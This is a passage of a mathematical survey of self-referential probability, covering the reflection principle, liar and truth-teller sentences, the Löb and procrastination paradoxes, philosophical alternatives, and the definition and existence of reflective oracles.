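A partial converse follows immediately. If ℙ assigns positive probability to the sentence a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. If ℙ(φ) were below a, the principle would require ℙ to assign probability 1 to P('φ') < a, leaving no probability for the interval. The same argument rules out values above b. ℙ therefore assigns probability zero to P('φ') differing from ℙ(φ) by a thousandth or more, and the same holds for any other fixed positive amount.

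### The probabilistic liar

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to P('G') < 1. Informally, G means "this sentence is not certain".

The sentence G is equivalent to P('G') < 1. Suppose ℙ(G) were below 1. By the reflection principle, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('G') < 1, and therefore to G, contradicting the assumption. Hence ℙ(G) = 1. By the same equivalence, ℙ also assigns probability 1 to the claim that G's probability is below 1.

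The error is smaller than any positive rational number, though. For every rational ε > 0, ℙ(G) is greater than 1 − ε, so the principle makes ℙ assign probability 1 to the statement that P('G') > 1 − ε. ℙ also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') < 1.

For any finite selection of these conditions, some ordinary number meets them, but no ordinary number meets them all. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does, so some model meets all the conditions. In such a model P('G') equals 1 − δ, where δ is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. A quantity like δ is called infinitesimal, and a model that contains one is non-standard. All of μ's weight falls on models of this kind, so ℙ gives no weight to models that contain only the ordinary numbers.

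Yudkowsky's example replaces 1 with 0.3, so that the sentence reads "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If ℙ assigned it less than 0.3, ℙ would also have to assign it 1, and if ℙ assigned it more than 0.3, ℙ would also have to assign it 0. ℙ must therefore assign it exactly 0.3. Since the sentence states that P('G') is less than 0.3, ℙ also assigns probability 0.3 to P('G') being just below 0.3, and it assigns the remaining 0.7 to P('G') being 0.3 or very slightly more.

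This also means that a ℙ whose only values are 0 and 1 can't satisfy the principle. In fact ℙ has to give every single model probability zero, as readers worked out in the discussion under Yudkowsky's announcement. Take a sentence K with ℙ(K) = 0.9, and let H be equivalent to "K is true, and P('H') < 0.4". If ℙ(H) were below 0.4, H would be as probable as K, which is 0.9. If it were above 0.4, H would have probability zero. So ℙ(H) = 0.4, and H splits K into one part with probability 0.4 and another with 0.5. Any model of K lies in just one of the two parts, and a similar sentence splits that part again. With a suitable threshold, each part is at most two thirds as probable as the whole, so after enough splits the probability of any one model is as close to zero as we like.

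### Why the inequalities are strict

G refutes two stronger principles that look more natural. One makes the implication run both ways, so that a < ℙ(φ) < b exactly when ℙ assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b. But ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 1, so the reverse direction would give ℙ(G) < 1, which we have just seen is impossible.

The other keeps the one-way implication but replaces < with ≤, which leaves no consistent value for ℙ(G). If ℙ(G) = 1, setting a and b to 1 makes ℙ certain that P('G') is exactly 1. This implies that G is false, so ℙ(G) should be 0. If ℙ(G) is less than 1, some rational b satisfies ℙ(G) ≤ b < 1, so ℙ is certain that P('G') ≤ b. This implies G, so ℙ(G) should be 1. When a reader asked whether closed intervals might permit a two-way principle, one of the paper's authors replied that they had tried them "a fair bit" without success.

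*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) reports a similar failure for axioms stated inside a formal theory. Its starting axioms are deliberately weak, but they become inconsistent if we add that any sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1. The derivation again uses a sentence equivalent to the claim that it does not itself have probability 1.

The existence proof depends on the fact that a true strict inequality stays true under small enough changes, while a true equation may not. If ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does every number close enough to ℙ(φ).

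### Why such a ℙ exists

Let S be the set of all coherent assignments over L′ that give every axiom of T probability 1. We can treat each assignment as a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence, all between 0 and 1. The proof uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to show that S contains a point that gives probability 1 to the right facts about itself. The theorem requires S to have three properties.

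S is not empty. T has a model, in which we can give P any meaning because T's axioms don't mention P. Giving probability 1 to the sentences true in that model and 0 to the rest yields a point of S.

S is convex. A weighted average of two coherent assignments corresponds to the same weighted average of their measures over models, so it is also coherent, and it still assigns probability 1 to T.

S is compact, which here means that every sequence of assignments in S has a subsequence that converges at every sentence to an assignment in S. We can choose a subsequence that converges at the first sentence, then a further subsequence of it that also converges at the second, and so on. The limit is coherent because each coherence rule involves only a few coordinates, and an equation or weak inequality that holds throughout the sequence still holds in the limit.

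Next we define a map f from points of S to subsets of S. For an assignment U, let R(U) be the set of sentences a < P('φ') < b for which a < U(φ) < b is true. Then f(U) is the set of all assignments V in S that give every sentence in R(U) probability 1. A fixed point is a U that belongs to f(U). It assigns probability 1 to every true strict inequality about itself, which is exactly what the reflection principle requires.

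Kakutani's theorem also makes three demands on f.

Each f(U) must be non-empty. Any finite set of sentences from R(U) mentions only finitely many φ, and for each of these we can let P('φ') be a rational number inside all the intervals those sentences give for it. So every finite subset of R(U) has a model in which T holds, and by the compactness theorem all of R(U) has one. The assignment that gives probability 1 to the sentences true in that model and 0 to the rest belongs to f(U). This step could fail if T had axioms about P. With the axiom P('0 = 1') > 1/2, for instance, no coherent ℙ could give T probability 1 and also satisfy the principle, since it would have to give "0 = 1" probability 0.

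Each f(U) must be convex. If two assignments both give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.

Finally, the graph of f must be closed. Suppose the assignments Uₙ converge to U, the assignments Vₙ converge to V, and each Vₙ belongs to f(Uₙ). We have to show that V belongs to f(U). Take any φ with a < U(φ) < b. Because the inequalities are strict, Uₙ(φ) also lies between a and b once n is large enough. For all such n, Vₙ gives the sentence a < P('φ') < b probability 1, so the limit V does too. If R(U) used ≤, this argument would fail, because Uₙ(φ) could approach a from below and never enter the interval.

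The theorem therefore gives a point U in f(U), and this U is the ℙ we wanted. On the coordinate of the liar sentence with threshold 0.3, the map is the one-dimensional example from the background section, with the jump at 0.3 instead of one half. Researchers later used the same method to prove that reflective oracles exist, and Wyeth and colleagues were still using it in 2025.

### What the proof leaves open

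The proof gives no way to work out ℙ(φ) for a particular φ, and Yudkowsky called the theory "nonconstructive" for this reason. A better proof could not fully solve this, because no program can compute a coherent ℙ that assigns probability 1 to T, with or without the reflection principle. If one could, then a program D could compute the probability of "D prints 0" to within 0.1 and print whichever digit the result makes unlikely, as in the diagonal argument from the background section. But T proves the output of any computation that finishes, so ℙ would have to assign probability 1 to the digit D prints, which is a contradiction.

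How far beyond computable such assignments must be depends on which sentences must get probability 1. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that no formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. If the assignment only has to respect what a theory can prove, as ℙ does, some examples are definable, but none are computable.

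The principle also doesn't single out one ℙ. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers truth-tellers, which are sentences H equivalent to P('H') > a, and finds that reflection allows H only the probabilities 0, a and 1 but doesn't obviously choose among them. With a = 1/2, a small change to the existence proof shows that 0 and 1 both occur. The modified proof starts with only those assignments in S that give H probability 1. For any such U, the sentence P('H') > 1/2 follows from R(U), so every V in f(U) also gives H probability 1. The rest of the proof is unchanged and yields a reflective ℙ that gives H probability 1. Starting instead with the assignments that give H probability 0 yields a reflective ℙ that gives H probability 0. A question about "the" reflective ℙ may therefore have no answer unless it specifies which one.

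The proof seems to rely on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without describing them, but a reader of the draft showed how to avoid it. L′ has only countably many sentences, so the step-by-step selection of subsequences above is enough for compactness.

Later work made the probabilities computable by no longer requiring them all to be right at once. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a process that revises its probabilities each day. It learns to recognise patterns in its own current probabilities, with error shrinking towards zero, and handles liar sentences about the probabilities it will assign on a given day.

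### Is it a loophole in Tarski's theorem?

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", as quoted in the walkthrough, treats Tarski's result as, in a sense, "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty".

The paper compares its approach with two older ones, both described in MIRI's excerpt from it. In Tarski's hierarchy of languages, no language contains its own truth predicate. The second approach treats some sentences, such as the liar, as neither true nor false. But then the fact that a sentence is undefined cannot be expressed in the language, and for a system that reasons about itself, the undefined sentences include many useful ones as well as the paradoxes. The reflection principle needs no hierarchy and gives every sentence of L′ a probability, including sentences about P.

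An error in the first draft shows how much this matters. The draft stated the theorem only for sentences φ of L, which don't contain P. A reader pointed out that this version is trivial, because we can take a single model of T and let P('φ') be 1 if φ is true in it and 0 if φ is false. This is Tarski's hierarchy again, with L′ as the stronger language that defines truth for L. The proof already covered all of L′, and the authors corrected the theorem's statement.

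Tarski's theorem still holds for L′. The obvious candidate for a truth predicate, P(x) = 1, fails for the liar sentence G, because in almost every model drawn from μ, G is true but P('G') is slightly less than 1.

The same reader worried more broadly that the theorem might implicitly bring in a second language. The principle is a statement about ℙ, but the theorem does not define ℙ in L′ and only adds a symbol that matches ℙ up to infinitesimals. This is a fair description, and Christiano later asked whether the gap could be closed by finding a formula that defines an assignment reflective about that same formula. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses this question, again using Kakutani's theorem.

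Abram Demski, who had been working on similar ideas, objected to the one-way implication. Tarski's condition on a truth predicate is an equivalence, True('φ') if and only if φ, and many earlier theories of truth avoid paradox by keeping only half of it. If φ always implies True('φ') but not the reverse, True holds of some sentences and also of their negations, which logicians call a "glut". If only the reverse implication holds, there are "gaps", where True holds of neither a sentence nor its negation. Demski thought the reflection principle looked like a glut theory. It also seemed possible to satisfy the principle trivially, by making ℙ certain of every sentence of the form a < P('φ') < b.

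Coherence rules out the trivial solution, since nothing coherent can be certain both that P('φ') is below 1/2 and that it is above 1/2. By the partial converse, if ℙ is certain that a < P('φ') < b, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, so both directions of the equivalence hold except possibly at the endpoints. Exact comparisons may fail at only one number for each sentence, whereas a typical glut or gap theory fails on whole sentences. One author was happy to accept this, remarking that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either. A reader said the small error would be satisfying if it were known to be unavoidable, and the liar sentence does rule out exactness for principles of this form.

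The endpoints matter very little to a reasoner that only wants to know roughly how much it trusts its own conclusions. They matter more for a theory of truth, because being true would correspond to having probability exactly 1, and that is one of the comparisons the principle doesn't guarantee. Tarski's conclusion about truth therefore still holds, even though the principle offers a way around it for belief.

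Other approaches have different drawbacks. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* extends the older idea of undefined sentences to probability, so the theory gives some sentences only a range of values, which may be as wide as 0 to 1. Łukasiewicz logic gives sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the classical liar gets 1/2. But then "G or not G", in the logic's weaker sense of "or", is also only half true, whereas ℙ gives it probability 1 because one of the two holds in every model. In 1994 Greg Restall showed that problems return when the logic combines a truth predicate with arithmetic and quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). *Infinitesimally False*, a later essay that Demski co-wrote, tries to avoid Restall's result by adding infinitesimal degrees of truth. It leaves open whether the resulting theory contains its own truth predicate or is only another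 hierarchy in which each theory defines truth for the smaller ones.

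## What the reflection principle cannot do

The reflection principle guarantees that ℙ's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate to within any margin, but not that ℙ believes this. An agent also needs that belief to decide whether to rely on its own later conclusions or on a successor's, but ℙ cannot believe the exact principle.

### The inner principle

We can call the 2013 principle the outer principle. The inner principle, I, is a single sentence of L′ that makes the same claim about the symbol P:

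for all φ, a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

Let C be the sentence that P is coherent and gives probability 1 to everything T proves. If a coherent ℙ gives T probability 1 and satisfies the outer principle, then ℙ gives "C and I" probability 0. The proof uses the liar sentence G, which T proves equivalent to P('G') < 1.

1. Take any model of T in which C and I are true, and suppose that P('G') is below 1 there.
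2. By C, P('G') is at least 0, so −1 < P('G') < 1 holds in the model. By I, P gives this inequality probability 1.
3. T proves that the inequality implies G. By C, P('G') is therefore 1, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So P('G') = 1 in every such model, which makes G false there.
5. ℙ therefore gives "C and I" at most the probability of "not G". But the outer principle forces ℙ(G) = 1, as the previous section showed, so "C and I" has probability zero.

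The inner principle is false, although it fails only by an infinitesimal amount. In a typical model, P('G') is 1 − δ for some infinitesimal δ. If P is coherent there, it also assigns 1 − δ to the equivalent sentence P('G') < 1, but the inner principle requires exactly 1.

Researchers working with Christiano had hoped for a ℙ that gave its own reflection principle positive probability. They could then have conditioned on the principle to get an assignment with more confidence in its own accuracy, and repeated the process. But they can't condition on the principle if its probability is zero. The conflict needs both principles, though. The same researchers reported, without publishing the proofs, that some ℙ satisfies the outer principle and assigns probability 1 to C, and that another assigns probability 1 to C and I but violates the outer principle. The second would wrongly assign probability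 1 to the claim that its probabilities for statements about itself are accurate.

We might try allowing a margin of error. For a particular φ, a and b and a rational ε > 0, consider the sentence

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

ℙ assigns probability 1 to every sentence of this form. This is immediate if the "if" part has probability zero. Otherwise the partial converse from the previous section gives a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, so ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε. The outer principle then implies that ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('φ') lying in this wider interval, and applying the principle again shows that ℙ assigns probability 1 to the "then" part.

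An agent would want the general statement, for all φ, a and b at once. This doesn't follow from the separate cases, because in a non-standard model "all φ" also covers objects that meet the model's definition of a sentence but correspond to no real sentence. Christiano reportedly had a proof that the general statement is impossible for small enough ε. A sketch of the idea included a warning that the argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. According to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the 2013 paper left open whether any useful weakening is both true of ℙ and asserted by ℙ.

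### Löb's theorem with probabilities

By Löb's theorem, a theory of arithmetic can prove "if θ is provable in this theory, then θ" only if it can prove θ. To see why, suppose the theory proves the conditional, and let J be a sentence provably equivalent to "if J is provable, then θ". If J is provable, the theory proves "if J is provable, then θ". It also proves that J is provable, because it can verify any proof it has. Together these give a proof of θ, and by our assumption θ holds. The theory can formalize this argument, so it proves "if J is provable, then θ". That statement is equivalent to J, so the theory proves J. It therefore also proves that J is provable, and θ follows.

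A probabilistic version of the argument would replace "provable" with "highly probable". Suppose ℙ is certain of "if P('θ') ≥ 0.8, then θ", and let J be equivalent to "if P('J') ≥ 0.9, then θ". The argument now fails at the step where the theory verifies its own proof. Under ℙ, P('J') ≥ 0.91 guarantees that P gives a probability near 1 to P('J') ≥ 0.9, but doesn't guarantee the same for P('J') ≥ 0.91. The argument therefore gives only "if P('J') ≥ 0.91, then θ", which is weaker than J. We can make the gap between the two thresholds arbitrarily small, but not zero.

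The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails when θ is "0 = 1". Since ℙ(0 = 1) = 0, the outer principle implies that ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('0 = 1') < 0.8. ℙ therefore also assigns probability 1 to "if P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.8, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part has probability 0. A probabilistic Löb theorem would then imply that ℙ(0 = 1) = 1, which is a contradiction. So ℙ can assign probability 1 to the statement that its own probability for "0 = 1" is below 0.8, whereas Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove that it doesn't prove a contradiction.

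The lack of a probabilistic Löb theorem also rules out one way of settling truth-tellers, which are sentences that assert their own high probability. In ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem settles any sentence equivalent to its own provability, because it shows that the sentence is provable and therefore true. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to settle truth-tellers in the same way. As the previous section showed, a truth-teller can have probability 0 under one reflective ℙ and 1 under another.

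### Trusting a successor

Avoiding Löb's theorem removes one obstacle to trusting a successor, but too much trust causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose infinitely many agents act one after another, all using the same reflective ℙ, and at least one of them should press a button. Let Eₙ be the claim that agent n or some later agent presses it. Agent n presses the button only if it assigns Eₙ₊₁ a probability below 0.9.

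Suppose ℙ(Eₙ) were below 0.9 for some n. Since Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, ℙ(Eₙ₊₁) would be below 0.9 too. By the outer principle, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('Eₙ₊₁') < 0.9, and so to agent n pressing the button. But then ℙ(Eₙ) would be 1, which contradicts the assumption. So ℙ(Eₙ) is at least 0.9 for every n, and nobody ever presses the button because every agent leaves it to a later one.

ℙ can even be certain that somebody presses the button while also being certain, for each n, that agent n doesn't. We can construct such a ℙ as in the truth-teller examples, by starting the existence proof with only the assignments that give every Eₙ probability 1. These beliefs are consistent because a non-standard model can contain an agent whose number is larger than every ordinary number.

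*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the same failure for reflective oracles. In the post's discussion, one participant notes that we can build agents that press the button, but they lack the trust in successors that we wanted. Another expects that discounting later benefits would solve the problem, but isn't sure that we should discount, because then for some finite time t, a wonderful civilization that lasts until t and then dies would be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

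Trust can also mean deferring to someone's probabilities. An agent might adopt the rule that φ is at least p likely, given that its own probability for φ is at least p. ℙ breaks this rule for Yudkowsky's sentence with the 30% threshold. If P's value for that sentence is at least 0.3, the sentence is false, so its probability given that condition is zero.

Deferring to someone else doesn't help. *Self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an argument that applies to any expert, including a successor. Consider the sentence "the successor gives this sentence a probability below one half". Given that the successor's probability is at least one half, the sentence is false, so the agent should give it 0. Given that it is below one half, the sentence is true, so the agent should give it 1. Either way, the agent must disagree with the successor.

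Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a paradox from the much weaker rule that the rational credence (degree of belief) in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is always 0. Let L be equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". If A is L, both halves of the rule's sentence are equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is 0. But L is equivalent to this conclusion, so we have proved L, and a sentence we have proved shouldn't have credence 0. The responses Schechter considers include rejecting the rule, accepting the contradiction, denying that L has a rational credence, and introducing a hierarchy like Tarski's. The 2013 approach offers another response, in which ℙ(L) is 0, but in almost every model P('L') differs from 0 by an infinitesimal amount, so L is false.

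Philosophers also debate an older principle called Reflection, which requires a coherent agent's credences to match its estimates of its future credences. Its defenders argue that someone who violates it would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Critics reply that this argument assumes agents are certain of their own credences. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) find that the disagreement depends on whether agents who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences.

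Using ℙ to make decisions causes further difficulties, as a reader showed in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Suppose an agent can choose A, which pays 10 if a sentence H is false and nothing otherwise, or B, which pays 5. If H is equivalent to P('H') < 0.1, then ℙ(H) = 0.1, so A should be worth 9. But suppose the agent compares expected payoffs conditional on each action, and ℙ is already certain that it will choose B. P may then give A an infinitesimal probability, and the outer principle does not limit the probability of H given A. If that probability is above one half, A seems to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as ℙ predicted. A reply suggested calculating each action's expected payoff directly, without conditioning on the action, and noted that players who did this would be in a Nash equilibrium.

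Logical induction (2016), the process from the previous section that revises its probabilities daily, has a weaker but computable form of self-trust. Conditional on its probability for a sentence being above p on some later day, its probability for that sentence today is at least about p. The error shrinks to zero over time, and the threshold is slightly blurred to keep liar sentences from causing problems.

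### Incoherent, undetermined and revised beliefs

Philosophers have approached the same paradoxes by asking what a rational person should believe about a sentence like π, "the probability of π is less than 1/2". *How to express self-referential probability* argues that banning such sentences would exclude too much. The usual restricted languages can't easily express "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something", because it refers to all sentences at once. Self-reference can also happen by accident. A candidate who doesn't know that they will win might announce, "I don't have much confidence in anything the next prime minister says today".

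A fully introspective person is certain whether their credence in π is below 1/2. As with the earlier liar sentences, if that credence were below 1/2, it would have to be 1, and otherwise it would have to be 0. Full introspection therefore conflicts with the laws of probability. The 2013 approach keeps the laws and weakens introspection, while the philosopher Michael Caie, in the same year, presented the conflict as a reason to doubt the laws.

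Caie also challenged the standard arguments for the laws of probability, including one based on accuracy. In that argument, a person's penalty is the sum of the squared distances between their credences and the truth values, which are 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. If someone's credences break the laws, some credences that obey them have a lower penalty whatever the facts are. For example, credences of 0.5 in π and 1 in "not π" have a penalty of 1.25 if π is true and 0.25 if it is false. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 lower those penalties to 1.125 and 0.125.

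Caie objects that a person's credence in π affects whether π is true. If the person has credence 0.5 in π and 1 in its negation, π is false and the penalty is 0.25. Switching to 0.25 and 0.75 makes π true and raises the penalty to 1.125. If we count only the penalty the person would actually receive, the first pair is the best possible, even though it is incoherent. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has a penalty of 0.5.

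Campbell-Moore replies that this standard has consequences that are hard to accept. It can require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and what it requires depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Caie's similar change to the betting argument leads to different requirements again. Campbell-Moore suggests that people should instead judge possible credences using the credences they already have. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 then expects a penalty of 0.5 from keeping them and 0.75 from switching to 0.5 and 1, so they have no reason to switch. Campbell-Moore also suggests that people shouldn't bet according to their credences when the bet is on a sentence like π.

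The main question is whether to judge beliefs by their effects, as we judge actions. Under Caie's standard, people can do better by holding beliefs that make the facts easier to match, which seems different from believing what the evidence supports. But rejecting the standard doesn't remove the original conflict with introspection.

To do that, Campbell-Moore adapts a method that Saul Kripke used for truth in 1975, which settles sentences in stages. For example, suppose a coin lands heads in one possible world and tails in another, each with probability 1/2. The method first settles facts about the coin, then sentences such as "heads has probability 1/2", then sentences about the probabilities of those, and continues until a further stage would add nothing. It never settles π, so the theory gives π only a range of values. Campbell-Moore then uses a truth predicate to restate introspection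 as the rule that if it is true that φ has probability at least a, then this is certain. The condition never holds for a problematic claim about π, so the rule is consistent.

This approach gives up both sharp probabilities and the certainty of "π or not π". A variant represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Each function obeys the usual laws, so "π or not π" is certain again, but π still has no single probability.

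Revision theories keep classical logic and the laws of probability, but repeatedly change the interpretation of the language. In one version, which extends work by Hannes Leitgeb, a sentence's probability is the fraction of steps so far at which it was true. Suppose π is true at the first step. Its probability is then 1, so it is false at the second step. The probability falls to 1/2, which is not less than 1/2, so π is false again at the third step. The probability is now 1/3, so π is true at the fourth step. From then on π alternates between false and true, and its probability tends to 1/2.

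The sequence continues beyond every finite step, and it is hard to justify calling any one of its interpretations correct. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, measure how often a sentence is true along such a sequence. They leave open how long the sequence should be. One suggestion is to continue to the first uncountable ordinal, because every sentence's full pattern of behaviour appears well before then.

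The 2013 approach gives every sentence a sharp probability in a single assignment, with classical logic and the usual laws. It gives up exact introspection and, as *How to express self-referential probability* points out, the Gaifman condition. This condition requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it. It can fail in the example of the agents who never press the button, where ℙ can assign probability 1 to some agent pressing it but, for every n, probability 0 to at least one of the first n agents pressing it. Leitgeb's construction also violates the condition, whereas Campbell-Moore's Kripke-style theory can satisfy a version of it.

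As we saw in the previous section, ℙ gives no weight to models that contain only the ordinary numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that we can avoid this if we give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive cases add up to the probability that one of them holds. The post constructs a measure on theories of the ordinary numbers that satisfies a version of the reflection principle. This measure breaks the additivity rule for the liar sentence G. For each n, it gives probability 0 to P('G') being at least 1 − 1/n but below 1 − 1/(n+1). Yet it gives probability 1 to P('G') being below 1, in which case one of these claims must hold.

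### Sets defined by probability

Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement also mentioned a more ambitious idea. In naive set theory every property defines a set, a rule known as unrestricted comprehension. Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to contradiction, because the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. The proposed replacement was that for every property φ there is a set S such that, for every x,

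P(x ∈ S) = P(φ(x)).

For Russell's set, this means that "S is a member of S" is as probable as "S is not a member of S", so each has probability 1/2.

The existence proof for ℙ can fail when the axioms mention P, and it fails for this rule. If a coherent assignment U gives "S is a member of S" a probability of 0.8, no model of the axioms has a P close to U, because the new axiom requires P to give that sentence 1/2. Participants in the discussion under the announcement agreed that a more modest extension should work. It would keep the standard axioms of set theory, which let a property define a subset of an existing set, and allow that property to mention P.

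Yudkowsky warned that the full idea was at an even earlier stage than the rest and "could easily not work out at all". A reader later asked what had happened to it and got no answer. No published theory seems to have followed.

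## Reflective oracles and Nash equilibrium, 2015

The 2013 reflection principle is about the probabilities of sentences. An agent choosing an action mostly needs only the probable results of running certain programs, some of which may be other agents. In late 2014 and early 2015, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators therefore replaced sentences with programs and developed the reflective oracle, a black box that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the same box. Agents that use it to choose their actions in a shared game always play a Nash equilibrium.

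### From sentences to programs

The first version, a function θ described in *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014), still took sentences as input. Given two sentences φ and ψ that can't both be true, θ returns a number between 0 and 1. The number is 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and anything in that range if neither is. Both sentences may mention θ. To choose between two actions, an agent lets φ be "the first action has the higher expected utility" and ψ be "the second action does", and takes the second action with probability θ(φ, ψ). This always maximizes expected utility, because θ can take any value in that range only when the two actions are equally good.

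Fallenstein avoids paradox by requiring every sentence to be open, which means that if it is true for one function θ, it stays true for every function close enough to θ. Without this restriction, a sentence φ could be equivalent to "θ(φ, not φ) is at least 1/2". If φ is true, θ(φ, not φ) is 0, so φ is false. If φ is false, θ(φ, not φ) is 1, so φ is true. This φ isn't open, because when the value is exactly 1/2, any decrease makes φ false. Strict inequalities don't cause this problem. If φ is "θ(φ, ψ) > 1/2" and ψ is "θ(φ, ψ) < 1/2", the value has to be exactly 1/2, and neither sentence is true.

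In a comment on the post, Christiano worried that few people would be able to follow it in this form, and suggested an oracle for programs instead. Given a program's code, this oracle would estimate the probability that the program outputs 1, as accurately as the user wanted. Christiano had discussed the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor a month later.

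The change made the mathematics simpler and easier to read. Fallenstein's proof had used an axiom beyond the standard ones of set theory, and anyone using θ had to check that their sentences were open. Programs need no such check, because a program can consult the oracle only finitely often in a limited time. A small enough change in the oracle's answer probabilities therefore makes only a small difference to what the program does in that time. If a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the probability that it has done so already exceeds p after some finite time, and so also exceeds p with any oracle close enough to the original. The infinitesimals of the 2013 approach are also no longer needed, because the probability that a program outputs 1 is an ordinary number. However, the oracle covers only what programs do, not every statement of arithmetic.

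According to jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, the first version of reflective oracles for programs always answered 0 about any program that could fail to halt with some oracle. This made it awkward to build a Solomonoff-style mixture, which has to include programs that don't halt. Fallenstein (2015) removed the restriction in *Multibit reflective oracles* by letting the oracle treat every program as if it always produced output.

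### What a reflective oracle is

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives the clearest definition for programs that output 0 or 1. A query (T, x, p) consists of a probabilistic Turing machine T, an input x and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The oracle O returns 0 or 1, and we write O(T, x, p) for the probability that it returns 1. Each call uses fresh randomness, so repeating a query can give a different answer.

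Let λ(1|x) and λ(0|x) be the probabilities that T, run on x with access to O, outputs 1 and 0. The oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a cutoff q with

λ(1|x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − λ(0|x)

such that O(T, x, p) is 1 whenever p < q and 0 whenever p > q. At p = q, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

If T always outputs a digit, the two bounds are equal and q is the probability that T outputs 1. The query is then whether this probability is greater than p. If T sometimes runs for ever, q also determines how the lost probability is divided between the two digits. The oracle answers as if T output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, and these probabilities are the completion of T. For example, the machine from the background section that prints 0 on heads and loops for ever on tails has λ(0|x) = 1/2 and λ(1|x) = 0. Its cutoff q can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and different reflective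 oracles may give it different values. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a single oracle may complete two machines differently even if they have the same output probabilities.

In 2016 Leike and colleagues used a looser definition, which lets the oracle answer arbitrarily at every threshold between the two bounds. For the machine above, such an oracle could answer 0 at threshold 0.1 and 1 at threshold 0.4, though no probability is both below 0.1 and above 0.4. Wyeth and colleagues returned to a single cutoff, partly because the looser definition is hard to extend to machines with more than two output symbols.

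A reflective oracle is not a halting oracle. Suppose T runs an ordinary program and outputs 1 if the program stops. If the program stops, q is 1. If it never stops, T outputs nothing, so q can be any number, including 1. An answer of 1 therefore doesn't show that the program stops.

A machine can use the oracle to find q to any accuracy by repeated halving, without ever running T. It first uses the threshold 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but the search still succeeds. For instance, if q is 1/2 and the first answer is 1, the search moves to the interval from 1/2 to 1, gets the answer 0 to every later query, and closes in on 1/2 from above. However, no finite number of queries can establish that q is exactly 1/2.

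### The machine that does the opposite

The program D in the background section defeated every predictor by doing the opposite of the prediction. With a reflective oracle, D can make the query (D, 1/2), which has no input, and output the opposite of the answer, so it does whatever the oracle reports as less likely.

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. D always halts and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, so its cutoff is q = 1 − r. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1, so r would be 1 and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0, so r would be 0 and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q = r = 1/2, and every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

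The oracle is random only at this threshold. It always answers 1 about D at threshold 0.49 and 0 at 0.51, and both answers are correct.

The oracle's probability of answering 1 can differ from the machine's probability of outputting 1. If D uses the threshold 1/3 instead, the same argument shows that D outputs 1 with probability q = 1/3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3. A machine that outputs the oracle's answer unchanged behaves like the truth-tellers of the 2013 theory. With the threshold 1/2, the definition allows its probability r of outputting 1 to be 0, 1/2 or 1.

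### Why reflective oracles exist

We have to find answer probabilities for all queries at once, though each may depend on many others. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved in *Reflective Oracles* that this is always possible. Their proof treats a machine partway through its computation as another machine, whose description includes its input and working memory. The proof has two families of unknowns, all between 0 and 1. The answer r(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The evaluation e(M) is the probability the oracle assigns to M outputting 1.

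Given any values for these unknowns, the following rules say which new values, r′ and e′, are allowed.

- r′(M, p) is 1 if e(M) > p and 0 if e(M) < p. If e(M) = p, it can be anything.
- If M has halted, e′(M) is its output, or any value if the output is neither 0 nor 1.
- If M's next step is an ordinary one that turns it into N, then e′(M) = e(N).
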